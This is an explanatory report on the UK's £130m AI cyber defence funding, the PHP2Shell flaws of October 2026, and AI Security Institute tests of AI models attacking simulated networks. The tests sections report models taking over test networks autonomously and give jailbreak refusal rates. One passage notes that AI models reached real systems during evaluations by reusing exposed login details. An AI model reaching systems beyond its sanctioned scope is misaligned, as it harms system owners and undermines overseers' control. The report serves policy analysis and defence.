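# The UK's £130m for AI cyber defence: the NERV Centre, the National Cyber Shield and the Manchester centre

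## What the government announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 24 October 2026 the UK Treasury announced £130m for two programmes that will use artificial intelligence to defend the country's computer systems. A new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (the NERV Centre) gets £70m to look for security flaws in the wider economy and in critical national infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power, water, health and telecoms. A National Cyber Shield gets £60m to use agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, in cyber defence. The Treasury also announced an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, which will train specialists. All three respond to a change in the threat, as AI systems now find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them faster than many organisations can repair them.

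HM Treasury made the announcement in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a statement published on the Saturday before the Budget. John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), AI Minister Kanishka Narayan and Security Minister Dan Jarvis put their names to it. Healey promised "a distinctively British approach to AI" and talked mainly about workers and growth. Narayan argued on security grounds that Britain has to stay ahead of threats ranging from cyber attacks to biological risks and cannot depend wholly on foreign technology.

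The Treasury described each cyber programme in one sentence. The NERV Centre will "deploy AI tools to identify cyber vulnerabilities" across infrastructure and the economy. The £60m for the Cyber Shield includes a £25m challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators. Officials will also scope a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, pointed out that the Treasury had not said when the AI tools would be used or how far they would act without human oversight.

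Stan reported the funding alongside the PHP flaws, weaknesses in a widely used web programming language that had just forced government websites across Europe offline. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* pointed to a longer build-up of concern, after models from the developers OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. That build-up probably explains the timing better, because the government had already announced the Cyber Shield in April and ministers rarely settle a Budget package in a few days. The PHP flaws help explain how people received the news more than why the Treasury decided to spend.

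### The sums

The Treasury listed four items under AI security, and the two cyber programmes are the smallest. A National AI Biosecurity Initiative gets £165m, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, gets a further £120m. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the security total at £415m, of which the £130m for cyber defence is about 31%.

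EconoTimes also counted £206m for other purposes, including a chip-design academy, local AI partnerships and investment in British AI companies. That brings the whole list to £621m, a total the government did not present. Cyber defence gets about 21% of it. Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security* (2026) described the full £600m as money to defend the public against AI threats, but about a third of it goes to industry, research and skills.

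Healey's first Budget followed on Wednesday 28 October. He told MPs that he wanted the public to benefit from AI on a footing of "sovereignty and security" (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) put the AI package at more than £700m by then and confirmed that the two cyber sums were unchanged. The package now also included £24m for cyber security in public services, including hospitals, schools and local authorities, and £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

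| Item | Sum | First appeared |
|---|---|---|
| NERV Centre | £70m | 24 October |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m, of which £25m is a challenge fund | 24 October |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 24 October |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | 24 October |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | 28 October |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 28 October |
| Manchester centre | none published | 24 October |

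The Manchester centre, in the last row, cannot have a separate share of the £130m, because the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield use it up between them. The larger Budget figure leaves no room for it either. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, gave the Budget's total for cyber defence as £154m, which is exactly the sum of £70m, £60m and £24m. The Treasury introduced the centre as a way to "develop talent" but gave no figure. EconoTimes, which itemised the announcement, listed the centre without a sum. Stan also gave no sum for it, and described it as an NCSC centre that will train government cyber and AI specialists. (The NCSC is the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security.) The NCSC will most likely pay for the centre out of one of the two larger sums or out of its existing budget. A month later Galbraith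 (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, still described the £130m as a bet on two programmes.

### Which years, whose budget, and is it new?

The Treasury did not say how many years the funding for either cyber programme would cover, although the same package promised £23m over three years for an AI Economics Institute and £10m per year for work on AI and jobs. Spent over two years, £70m would provide £35m a year, enough for a substantial operation; over five, it would provide £14m a year. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that all the Budget's policies are fully funded over the forecast, which runs to 2031-32, but it does not give dates for individual programmes. The Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, will take place in 2027, according to Healey's *Budget 2026 speech* (2026).

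The Treasury's two sentences do not settle which department will answer for the spending, and the body that will run the programmes, the department that makes the policy and the ministers who announced the money are all in different parts of government. Martin reported that the Budget places the NERV Centre at the NCSC and that the £60m pays for the first phase of the NCSC's Cyber Shield. "First phase" implies later ones, whose cost is unknown. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's cyber and signals intelligence agency, but the culture department is now responsible for national cyber security policy. The cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, holds posts in that department and in the business department, but was not among the three ministers on the Treasury's statement. Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) was also published under two departments, the Cabinet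 Office and the business department.

Martin called the £154m "new funding", much of it announced before Budget day. The Treasury called the NERV Centre "new" and AISI's £120m "additional", but used neither word for the £60m. The NCSC has been working on the Cyber Shield since April, so the idea is not new. These descriptions do not establish whether the £130m adds to what the NCSC would have received anyway or partly replaces it.

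### How the £130m compares

In January 2026, ministers published a £210m cyber plan for the government's own systems. The £130m announced in October is about 62% of that sum. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), a statement to Parliament from what was then the science and technology department, committed the government to security requirements equivalent to those it expects of essential services. According to City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks*, the plan centres on a government cyber unit that coordinates risk management and incident response, and on tougher expectations of suppliers.

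In April the government announced £90m. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister presented this as the government's side of a bargain, saying that if it asks every serious organisation to meet a minimum standard of cyber security, it owes them something in return. The October package is about 1.4 times as large as the April one. Neither comparison shows relative annual spending, because we don't know how many years the £130m covers. The purposes also differ, since the January plan pays largely for organisation and response, the April money was for businesses, and most of the October money pays for AI tools and the companies that build them.

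All of these sums are small compared with the damage a cyber attack can cause. Martin cited an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9bn, nearly fifteen times the £130m. The two programmes would pay for themselves many times over if they prevented one attack of that size, but this comparison doesn't show whether they will.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

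A simple hypothetical case makes it easier to judge what the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield are supposed to do. A town council has a web page where residents report broken street lights and attach a photograph. The council bought the software from a small company that sells the same product to three hundred other councils. The company's programmers forgot to make the page check that each upload is a photograph, so it accepts any file, including a small program named to look like one.

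The missing check is a **vulnerability**, or flaw, which means a weakness in software or its set-up that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. It does no harm by itself and may remain for years. An **exploit** is a working method of attack that uses the vulnerability. Here, the attacker uploads the disguised program and then opens the web address where the council's server has stored it, which makes the server run it. The attacker can then read residents' names and addresses, or try to move from that server to the council's other machines. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit for it are separate tasks, and a person or an AI system may be good at one and poor at the other.

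**Exposure** is the part of an organisation, or of a country, that an attacker can reach, usually over the internet. The council's page is exposed because anybody can open it. If the council ran the same software on a machine in a locked office with no outside connection, the vulnerability would be the same, but there would be almost no exposure. A list of flaws alone is therefore a poor guide to danger, because a minor flaw on a public website may matter more than a serious one that no outsider can reach.

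The company does not yet know about its mistake, so no fix exists. Security specialists call this kind of **previously unknown flaw** a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. If a researcher finds the flaw first and tells the company privately, the company can prepare a repair before attackers hear of it. If a criminal finds it first, all the councils are open to attack and have no update to install.

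A **patch** is a software update that removes a vulnerability. The company writes it once, but every council that uses the software has to install it, and a careful council will test it first in case it breaks something else. Once the patch is out, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out where the weakness was, so a council that waits a month to install it may be at greater risk than before the patch came out. The **time to fix** is the time between the discovery of a flaw in a system and its removal from that system. It depends at least as much on the council's staff and routines as on whoever found the flaw.

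Some councils will be running a version so old that the company no longer supports it, and they may never get a patch. Specialists call a backlog of such old, unrepaired technology "technical debt". Galbraith quoted Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who warned that decades of "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed to AI-powered attacks.

The Treasury's sentence on the NERV Centre covers the first of these steps, finding vulnerabilities. The April plan for the Cyber Shield, as Martin described it, went further. AI systems would both find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. Neither programme deals with the company that forgot the check, but the government announced in the Budget that it will consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for breaches. For now, Martin noted, the Cyber Security and Resilience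 Bill before the House of Lords places no obligations on software developers.

### What AISI and the NCSC do

AISI tests the most powerful AI models before their developers release them. For cyber security, it measures how well a model can find flaws and turn them into exploits. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI's scientists were evaluating the newest generation of models on 12 October, after work with the developers and the US government. The results give the government an idea of what attackers may soon be able to do, but they do not by themselves identify the flaws in a particular system, such as a council's website.

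That is closer to the NCSC's job. The NCSC, which completed its tenth year in August, advises everyone from families to large organisations and takes reports of attacks (NCSC, 2026). It handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the year before the CYBERUK speech, over twice as many as in the previous year. It already scans internet-connected devices in Britain and warns organisations whose systems are exposed or vulnerable. It is also working out with AISI how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office thinks these incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

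Much of what the NCSC offers is advice. Its code of practice for secure software is voluntary, and in November 2025 a House of Commons committee urged ministers to make it legally binding, with penalties. In the street-light case, the NCSC could warn the council about the flaw, but the council would still have to install the patch. The Security Minister told businesses in April that the government can set standards, share intelligence and offer support, but cannot take their decisions for them.

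## The PHP flaws of October 2026

Three days before the Treasury's announcement, the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers and assembles a page each time a visitor asks for one. WordPress, Joomla, Drupal and the software behind Wikipedia all depend on it, according to Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a report from the Google-owned security firm Wiz. PHP2Shell is the nickname of the two flaws. (A shell is a program for giving a computer commands.)

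In the street-light case, one company's mistake left three hundred councils open to attack. A mistake in PHP affects the programs that run on it, so an organisation can be exposed even if its own code has no errors. The security firm Wordfence confirmed to site owners that updating WordPress does not help either, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026). The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, pointed to PHP's wide use in its advisory. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) gives the usual estimate, from the survey site W3Techs, that more than 70% of all websites use PHP, but an attack would not have worked on all of them. The headline of *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) described a flaw that "could take down 70% of the internet", which is much more than the estimate supports.

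An attacker who exploited the flaws could run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Malwarebytes warned that attackers could then steal data, alter pages or install a backdoor, a hidden way back in (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Wiz added that attackers might also read parts of a server's memory. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

### An old bug that nobody had proved dangerous

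The underlying problem had been on record for years. *php2shell*, by Calif, the small security firm that found the first flaw, begins with the researcher Stefan Esser's discovery in 2004 of a way to attack PHP when it ran out of memory. In 2020 somebody reported a seemingly harmless bug that also involved running out of memory. Auditors found it again in 2024 but did not prove that anyone could exploit it, so it stayed in the code. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) treats this as a consequence of technical debt and notes how small the team of maintainers is.

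In the summer of 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme through which OpenAI paid for an audit of PHP's source code. Calif says it started on 30 July and made its first discovery on 1 August. Its researchers had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol questions based on Esser's old findings. The first result gave them a way to take over a WordPress site, and they then found two more reliable variants. They had working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and its own tool.

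The companies disagree about how much the models contributed. OpenAI presented the find as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Wiz thought the chain of steps needed to exploit them was close to the limit of what human researchers could manage. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Each company has a commercial interest in its account, since it sells either models or expertise, but the record partly supports both views. People had twice found the bug without AI but failed to show that it was dangerous, and earlier AI audits had also missed the danger. AI seems to have helped most in turning a known bug into a working exploit, and the people using it knew where to look.

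Calif also said it had used only generally available models and no special tooling. If so, capable attackers had access to the tools needed to do the same work.

### Two months of secrecy, then a leak

OpenAI led a group of maintainers, researchers and security companies that kept the flaws secret for about two months. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits PHP's maintainers with the fixes and release, while companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections in advance. The group tried to publish the flaws and patches together because, Krazit wrote, current models can quickly produce exploits for newly discovered flaws. They set the release for 3pm British time on Wednesday 21 October.

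The flaws did not stay secret that long. Amazon's threat researchers later found that somebody had tried to exploit them on 17 October against one of the company's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. The researchers saw more attempts from about 3am British time on 21 October, apparently by several groups. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a working exploit had appeared online before the patches. According to one rumour, a technology company had broken the agreed silence after seeing attacks. Amazon could not tell how the attacker of 17 October had learned of the flaws. A leak is the obvious explanation, but an attacker with tools similar to Wiz's might also have found them independently, as Wiz did within weeks of Calif.

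News of the flaws was public before a patch was available. The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* asked British organisations to identify every system that ran PHP, starting with internet-facing ones, and to monitor them for malicious activity. It said organisations that could not update immediately should consider taking systems offline. The NSA and CERT-EU, the cyber security team for the EU's institutions, gave similar advice.

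Many site owners did take their websites offline before the fix was ready, during what Constantin described as two frantic days. The Dutch government's cyber security centre took down its own website as a precaution. Stan reported that government sites across Europe went offline but did not name them, so it is hard to say how many were British or how long they were down. These precautions caused most of the disruption that the public noticed, but they may have been justified, since nobody knew on 21 October how well the exploits worked.

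The patches arrived at 2:30pm British time, half an hour early, according to Rijo (2026), in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*. PHP's maintainers called updating "the only safe choice". How quickly a server was updated depended on who maintained it. The hosting company DreamHost protected its customers by updating its entire network for them. PHP published fixes for four recent version lines, from 8.2 to 8.5, but Wiz traced the flaws back as far as version 5.4, and many servers still run outdated versions, as Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Those servers need an upgrade to a newer version or a fix from their operating system's supplier, and either can take much longer than a routine update. Makers of network equipment also had to check their own products. Kovacs (2026), in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to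 PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, listed advisories from Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Red Hat.

### What the attackers managed

By the morning of 26 October, a monitoring group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, with the busiest hour so far coming that same morning, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had meanwhile recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers. Karimi had set up the decoys to make the attack easy, so the break-ins showed that it could work, but not that it would work everywhere.

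No mass exploitation followed. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement that had tied an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, because it could not confirm the connection. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said that the whole industry had spent a week applying AI models to the problem, and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks were still not happening. According to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, whose explanation Tsai passed on, the attack works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy server ordinary visitors' requests tend to disrupt it.

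The outcome could still be much worse if criminals built something like the private exploit held by another security firm, Trail of Bits. Its chief executive described the exploit as "production-grade", able to work on ordinary servers under load. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, the security researcher James Pavur (2026) took up a popular fear and asked whether AI now let "uplifted randos" hack any website with a few good prompts. He tested this with an unpatched server and a Bitcoin reward for whoever broke in. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reported that a hacker broke in and claimed the reward. This shows that the server was unsafe, but not that anybody could have broken in.

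The most serious evidence came later, when Dream Research, a security company's research team, described what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. The attackers had combined the PHP flaws with a second exploit that gave them greater powers once inside. Dream's researchers had found the traces on 25 October, a day before SC Media UK wrote that it knew of no public reports of successful exploitation. These accounts can both be true because victims and investigators often wait before they publish. Other break-ins may also be unreported, so 25 is a minimum, though it is very small compared with the millions of sites that run PHP.

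More bugs followed the first fixes. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a related bug for which PHP planned no emergency patch. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another, which emerged in late November and reopened the same route of attack. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The damage known so far looks modest for a flaw of this kind, but many owners patched or switched off within hours, and nobody can say how much worse it would have been if they had waited.

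### The race between a fix and an attack

As the street-light case showed, a patch reveals where the flaw was. An attacker still has to work out what was wrong with the old code, build an exploit and make it reliable enough to use on other people's systems. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. AI models can now read the changes, suggest attacks and test them without a break, so system owners have less time to install the update.

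Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that WordPress fixed two serious flaws on 17 July 2026. Searchlight Cyber, the security firm that published the advisory, withheld the technical details to give site owners time to update. Exploit code still began to appear in public within hours, because other researchers had started comparing the fixed code with the old. Searchlight had made its own discovery using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the model took just over ten hours and about $25 to find a way into WordPress and develop it into full control of a server.

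Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch is available. In May Google's threat researchers found a criminal exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and the style of the code suggested that an AI model had written it. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google and the software's maker dealt with the flaw before the criminals could launch their planned mass attack. The PHP attempts of 17 October also came before the fix.

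There are two periods of danger. During the first, a few people know of the flaw and no patch exists, so secrecy is the main protection. Secrecy gets weaker as more people help write and test the fix, and as AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage procedure that OpenAI has since drawn up for disclosing flaws found by AI, in which the maintainers decide who learns first. The second period begins when the patch is released and lasts until every owner has installed it. PHP's experience suggests that attackers now start trying almost at once, but can still take a good while to succeed on a large scale if the exploit is difficult.

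### Did the flaws lead to the funding?

The dates may suggest a link between the flaws and the funding, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, made that connection in a comment that Stan quoted. He called the week "a stark reminder that AI exposes some of our digital world's weaknesses" and said that "we need to padlock our systems". His view of why the spending makes sense is well informed, but he no longer runs the agency, and we cannot tell from his comment when the Treasury settled the sums.

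The Cyber Shield's start in April suggests earlier planning. According to Stan, Narayan told the BBC in the same week as the PHP fixes that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in some public bodies. The government was therefore probably already using AI for the kind of work it now wants the NERV Centre to do. The PHP flaws may still have affected the final sums, or how much prominence ministers gave to cyber defence. A Treasury paper from before 21 October that included the £70m would settle most of the question, but none has been published.

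The case also complicates the argument for a centre that looks for flaws, because private researchers found these ones and an American company paid for the audit. On 21 October, British organisations needed to know where they were running PHP and to have somebody available to update it that afternoon.

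## Tests of how well AI finds and exploits flaws

The companies that made the PHP discoveries chose which successes to publish, whereas AISI sets each model a fixed task and reports failures too. AISI's results since April 2026 are the main official measure of the threat that prompted the £130m in funding.

### The Last Ones

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own.

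In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI first tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each of these exercises tests one skill, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) that represents a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's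 Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. Its designers had left a route for the models to find, nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

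A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network and never properly attempted the industrial part. A month later AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but they show that a model can finish both ranges.

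AISI now needed harder tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the existing ones as saturated and said the jump in performance made forecasting unreliable. According to the news aggregator gentic.news, AISI had shortened its estimate of how long AI cyber ability takes to double from 8 months to 4.7. The site attributed the change to Mythos Preview, but it also dated the new estimate to February, two months before Anthropic announced the model. If the dates are right, progress was already speeding up.

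### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a much harder range on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range, Zero Energy, represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's defences. General business, management and research have separate systems of accounts and permissions, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Administrators with special powers work from a dedicated machine. Computers inside the network sign or encrypt what they send each other and run software that monitors for malicious activity.

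According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose of the Zero Energy range was to test whether a model could find a way in that experts had missed. The experts had studied the design to work out how an attacker might approach it, and AISI had not planted a route. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems and no internet access. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further help.

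The institute tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in the autumn.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it might not always succeed, even on this range. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be luck, although AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

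GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used those figures, but a typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares making a test with passing it. AISI gave no estimate of how long human attackers would need. AISI's own April tests offer a more useful comparison. Each attempt in those tests could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million on a much harder network, so a bigger token allowance does not explain the improvement.

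AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

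Ministers had the April and May results when they settled the funding, but not the result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, after the Budget.

### How far the result applies

AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, which make a model refuse many requests for help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An ordinary user would therefore find it much harder than AISI did to get such help, although GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse roughly one request in twelve. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, whom it still monitors.

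An error in the network's configuration also gave the models a better start than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. In the street-light case, the attacker would begin with access to the council's internal network and would not need the faulty upload page.

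This limits what we can conclude from the twelve successes about breaking in from outside. It matters less for the overall danger, because attackers can often get a foothold easily. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

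The lack of defenders is probably the more serious limit. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them. A real team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, suggests that the newer models have not become much better at hiding. It gives GPT-6 Astra 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though one of these models solved Zero Energy in every completed run and the other never did.

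AISI had also turned off a set of ordinary Windows security features, including one that isolates login secrets, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. This could have helped or hindered the models, since a larger, messier network offers more ways in but takes longer to explore.

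Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no human expert to guide them, and AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve their results, so it calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI gives a model that rating if, without human intervention, it can either build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating on the second ground. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but did not see it succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if Zero Energy, which had a set-up error and lacked some protections,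 was not fully hardened.

The result is strong evidence that a model with initial access to a reasonably well-built but unmonitored network can take control of its most sensitive part for a few hundred dollars. It is much weaker evidence that a model can break in from outside or stay hidden from people who are looking for it.

### Project Glasswing and British access

Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100m in credits for using the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes it as "differential access", meaning that some users get a capability before others, and says its members are a few major technology companies. OpenAI has a similar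 programme, Daybreak.

AISI is the clearest case of British access to Mythos Preview. It tested the model in April, and its May results cover the version that Glasswing's partners were using. The institute did not say whether the NCSC, a government department or any operator of British infrastructure could also use the model on its own systems. AISI could tell ministers how dangerous the model was, but a water company would still need someone to run it against the company's own network. AI tools had found flaws in some public bodies by October, but that does not show that any of those bodies had Mythos Preview in the spring.

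British organisations also gained indirectly. The partners included the cloud business AWS, the network company Cloudflare and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and their repairs protect customers everywhere. In the street-light case, though, neither the small company that sells to councils nor the councils would have had such help. Narayan's warning about depending wholly on foreign technology has some force here, because an American company decided who could use the strongest available model for defence.

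### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The NERV Centre's value depends on how well AI finds flaws, which most of the tests don't measure. Zero Energy comes closest because the models had to find their own route. But AISI counted only whether they took control at the end, so a model that found ten weaknesses but couldn't use any of them would have scored zero.

In June the research group Epoch AI examined Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at the two abilities separately. For exploitation, the group combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

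Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so no gap could show. Newer, harder tests and AISI's tests of the later version showed a clear gap between the two models.

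There was no good benchmark for discovering flaws, so Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity from 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Among Glasswing's partners, Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

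Epoch AI did not accept this as proof of a leap in AI's ability to find flaws. Glasswing had brought a lot of new money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

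The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports the doubts better. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing began. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find, while most British organisations' systems have been checked far less thoroughly.

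Epoch AI thought the practical gain might come from better sorting of the findings. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was, partly because it could try to build an exploit and see whether it worked. For a national centre, this could matter more than the number of flaws found, because if a tool reports a thousand possible flaws and nine hundred are false, the people who check them will be the bottleneck.

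Evidence since June strengthens the case that AI finds serious flaws, but it doesn't settle how much better each new model is at finding them. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates over the summer. Better discovery of flaws could explain this, but so could more spending. The two teams that found the PHP flaws both used GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. A model can evidently be very useful for finding a flaw in a program and still be unable to take over a protected network.

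GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's "Vulnerability Research and Exploitation" tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The category combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so the score does not show which ability improved. Because GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, the tasks also cannot show whether the next model is better.

High scores on old flaws can also mislead. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian technology company noze, notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws from a description, but only 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The company reads the 100% as a sign that the original test was exhausted. The gap may also exist because models have seen older flaws discussed in their training data. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do with a newly discovered flaw.

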